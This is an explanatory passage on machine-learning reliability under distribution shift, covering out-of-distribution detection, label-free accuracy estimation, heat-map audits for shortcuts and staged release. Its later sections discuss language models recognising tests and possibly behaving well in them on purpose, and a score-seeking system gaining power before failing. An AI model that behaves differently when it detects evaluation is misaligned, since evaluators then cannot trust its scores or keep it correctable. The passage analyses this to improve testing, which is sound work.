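Li, Lu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The detector's AUC for separating the dogs from the familiar classes was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network was never trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

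A better distance formula can't fully solve this. The researchers took features from four networks trained on ImageNet and used them to train a simple classifier on pictures labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. Even with those labels, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets. In another test, they kept only the components of the features that best separated a particular unfamiliar set from ImageNet. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the components that worked best for one set made the detector worse on others, so tuning it on icons could make it worse at detecting masks.

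Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks, groups of networks and training on sample outliers don't fix the underlying mismatch, and they call the approach fundamentally flawed. Their examples prove that the detectors have blind spots but don't show how often these matter in use. They acknowledge that detectors sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks. An icon looks so unlike a portrait that even a crude detector might flag it, if the network has kept a feature that distinguishes the two.

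### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) continues 2022 work by Fang and colleagues on whether a detector trained only on familiar classes can, in principle, learn to do well on inputs from unknown classes too. A problem is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will very probably get close to the best achievable performance. Fang proved that no method can do this under certain conditions, then identified practical situations where those conditions don't hold and detection is learnable.

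Suppose a classifier learned from studio portraits, a few of which are plain and unsmiling, like passport photographs, and an engineer wants to build a detector for unfamiliar pictures. If the unfamiliar pictures turn out to be passport photographs, the best detector may have to flag plain faces and accept some false alarms. If they turn out to be icons, flagging plain faces only causes false alarms. The training portraits are the same in both cases, so the engineer can't use them to determine which detector to build.

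Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number needed can depend on the case. Several of the impossibility results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. But an engineer who doesn't know which case applies may not know how many examples are enough.

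### An unfamiliar input can still get the right label

Even a perfect detector of new inputs would not reliably identify errors, because a classifier can label some new inputs correctly. A smile classifier trained on studio portraits may still be right about a night-time snapshot, whereas a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" can't be right about an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues note that researchers treat both inputs as out-of-distribution, although they often want the classifier to handle changes like the first.

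A detector that examines only the picture can also make the opposite mistake. It finds nothing unusual in the shop staff's compulsory smiles, although the label "happy" is often wrong for them.

False alarms are also a practical problem. Suppose a detector catches 95% of icons and wrongly flags 5% of other pictures, which would be a good result on many benchmarks. A service that receives a million pictures a day, ten of them icons, would get about 50,000 flags. About one flag in 5,300 would be an icon, and the staff would probably stop checking long before they found one.

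### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes engineers have plenty of pictures from the new source but can't afford to label them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate accuracy from how often networks agree. Agreement is the share of pictures to which two networks give the same label, so engineers can compute it without knowing the correct labels.

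The method builds on the finding that accuracy on a new source often lies on a straight line when plotted against held-out accuracy. Baek and colleagues plotted agreement between pairs of networks in the same way. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. The table gives each line's slope and the share of the variation it explains.

| New source | Accuracy: slope, variation explained | Agreement: slope, variation explained |
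|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.946, 99.7% | 0.972, 99.3% |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 0.952, 99.8% | 0.954, 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834, 99.5% | 0.870, 99.6% |
| Animals, new camera traps | 0.700, 73.8% | 0.411, 42.4% |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 0.373, 26.3% | 0.381, 22.6% |

An engineer can measure the agreement line without labels and use it in place of the accuracy line. Both lines use the probit transform Φ⁻¹. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, the agreement line is

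Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.972 × Φ⁻¹(held-out) − 0.274

For a network with 76% held-out accuracy, this gives an estimate of about 66%. The line fitted to the true labels, with slope 0.946 and intercept −0.309, gives about 64%. Across the datasets where the pattern holds, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most two percentage points.

The poor fit in the last two rows of the table is also useful as a warning. A hospital could use it to find, without labelling any of its slides, that a high held-out score doesn't reliably predict accuracy on them. The method's estimates are less accurate in such cases, though they were still better than those of the rival methods tested. Another limit is that linear classifiers, decision-tree methods and other older techniques don't show the match between the two lines, and nobody had fully explained why neural networks do.

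Estimating accuracy from how often networks agree can fail badly when the networks share a mistake. Two networks that classified digits by colour alone in Colored MNIST would agree on every digit in both the training and test data. The estimate would show no loss of accuracy, but their actual accuracy would fall from about 85% to 10%. Baek and colleagues left for future study the cases where better held-out accuracy goes with worse accuracy on other data, and they accept that no method can work for every shift without assumptions.

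The estimate is also an average over the new source, so if one picture in 100,000 is an icon, the networks' labels for icons barely affect either agreement or accuracy. Agreement can't be measured at all until someone has collected pictures from the new source.

### Inspecting what a classifier relies on

Saliency maps, also called heat maps, can expose a shortcut, as one did with the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture. Researchers call this reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

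Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well such methods work on problems that included a smile classifier. They used only 1,000 CelebA portraits, 800 for training and 200 for validation, to imitate fields such as medicine where data is scarce. They put a watermark in the corner of each portrait, bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others.

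The classifier scored 94.0% on the validation portraits. On a test with equal numbers of all four combinations of smile and watermark, it scored 51.3% overall and only 7.3% on the worst combination. The validation set contained four exceptions, two of each kind, and the classifier got all four wrong, but this lowered its validation score by just two percentage points.

Delzer and Bender made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the classifier's output to the pixels, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to an output of 4, they receive 3 and 1. The maps clearly showed that the classifier used the watermark. For some smiling faces, it ignored the mouth altogether.

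A few heat maps can miss a shortcut that affects only some pictures, and nobody can study thousands of heat maps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect them by group. One group might contain heat maps for faces classified by the mouth, and another might contain those for faces classified by the watermark.

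SpRAy worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of coloured squares, where the misleading cue was the brightness of the background. On the smile data, it found 13 of the 20 exceptions but mixed them with 29 ordinary portraits. In a second version of the smile data, where the watermark was evenly split among unsmiling faces, it gave no usable result. It also failed on hair colour, where the cue was the person's sex.

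Even these results depended on already knowing about the cue. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't know about the cue could have done the same. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2022 that explanations often fail to reveal cues nobody suspects, which are the ones an audit most needs to find.

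Audits sometimes reveal unexpected cues. In the tumour slides, SpRAy grouped some pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image and happened to appear only with healthy tissue. In the hair-colour data, it often grouped portraits by background colour. Delzer and Bender had planted neither cue. They did not measure how much either one affected the classifiers' accuracy, so both are only possible shortcuts.

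Heat maps have a more basic limit in the smiley icon example. A classifier that has learned "a curve" and one that has learned "a person smiling" should both respond to the mouth in a portrait. The heat map would highlight the mouth, as expected, in both cases, so an auditor might approve the wrong rule.

### Finding and removing a feature inside the network

Other methods use the network's internal features instead of the pixels. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a watermark. Researchers can find it by training a simple classifier to separate the network's activity on pictures with and without the watermark. They then measure how sensitive the network is to the watermark by calculating how much a small step in that direction changes the output.

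The same direction can help repair the network. Projection removes the watermark's direction from the network's activity, while a sensitivity penalty trains the network to respond less to it. Delzer and Bender compared both methods with the older remedies on the smile classifier. Each table cell gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then the accuracy on the worst group.

| Repair | With true watermark labels | With labels from SpRAy |
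|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% / 7.3% | 51.3% / 7.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 57.5% / 34.1% | 54.0% / 18.8% |
| Group-robust training | 56.3% / 4.8% | 59.6% / 40.8% |
| Projection | 65.9% / 27.6% | 64.6% / 34.6% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 68.7% / 32.6% | 57.0% / 12.6% |
| Counterfactual examples | 79.6% / 51.2% | needs no labels |

The older remedies did much worse here than on Waterbirds, partly because each rare group had only eight training portraits. Last-layer retraining also had to reuse training images, although the method's original paper recommends images the model hasn't trained on.

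The best method used counterfactual examples. A generator network altered each portrait until the classifier changed its label, and a judge then checked whether the person's expression had really changed. If only the watermark had changed, the altered portrait went into the training set with its original label. This method doesn't require a list of suspected cues, but it does require a reliable judge, which in the experiment was another network, trained on balanced data without the watermark correlation. Bender helped invent the method, so a test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. A generator trained only on portraits is also unlikely to draw a smiley icon, so the judge would probably never have one to reject.

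A team can know about the cue, have labels for it and still choose a bad repair if its validation set has too few examples from the rare groups. Group-robust training had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's poor ones. Poorer labels can't plausibly explain the higher accuracy. Delzer and Bender attribute it to choosing between settings with a validation set that had only two portraits in each rare group. Suppose 50 settings each produce a classifier that is right on 30% of a rare group. Each classifier has a 9% chance of getting both portraits right. If their errors are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will do so and look perfect on that group.

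### When a model can recognise a test

A language model's test may differ from ordinary use in ways that the model can detect. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is no longer a leading one, so its score is not an estimate for the models of late 2026.

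A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But features that mark a text as a test, such as a tidy multiple-choice format or an implausible story, can act like any other cue. If good behaviour in training went together with these features, a model may behave less well without them. This requires no plan to deceive, as with the models trained on poisoned fish recipes.

A model that plans ahead could also behave well in a test on purpose, as in Yudkowsky's example of a machine that waits until it can win. From a good score alone, evaluators could not tell which of these explanations is right, or whether the model simply behaves well everywhere. More realistic tests help with both problems. Evaluators can also give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare its behaviour, much as the robot researchers changed the visual cues but kept the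 instruction the same.

### Releasing a system in stages

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing and monitoring systems in the setting where people will use them. Developers can start with a silent trial, in which the system processes real inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. They can then release it to a small share of users and expand the release only if the system works well. This exposes the system to inputs that nobody thought of while the developers can still easily change or withdraw it.

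Suppose the service with a million pictures a day opens first to 1% of its users. It will then receive about one icon every ten days instead of ten a day. Suppose also that the classifier accepts every icon and users report one in ten of these errors. On average, the first report will come after ten errors, whatever the size of the release. That takes about a day in a full release and about 100 days in a 1% release. A month-long pilot at 1% would have about a 74% chance of ending without a report.

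Staged release helps after the first error is reported. If the engineers need two weeks to fix the problem, a full release will produce another 140 errors in that time, while the 1% release will produce only one or two. Staged release limits the damage from failures that are tolerable in small numbers. It does much less when the first failure is a disaster, as when Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

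People monitoring a classifier can easily notice a sudden change in the number of alarms. Nurses at Michigan, for example, complained about the extra sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. Missed cases are harder to count because someone has to find the correct answer by other means. A smile classifier that mistakes compulsory smiles for happiness could run for years with steady outputs.

Small releases can also leave out the conditions that cause a failure. For example, people who want to exploit a classifier have little reason to study it while few people use it. A system that itself searches for high scores may do well at every early stage for the reason Yudkowsky gave, and its developers then have good grounds to give it more power. Once the failure begins, monitoring helps only if people can still stop the system.
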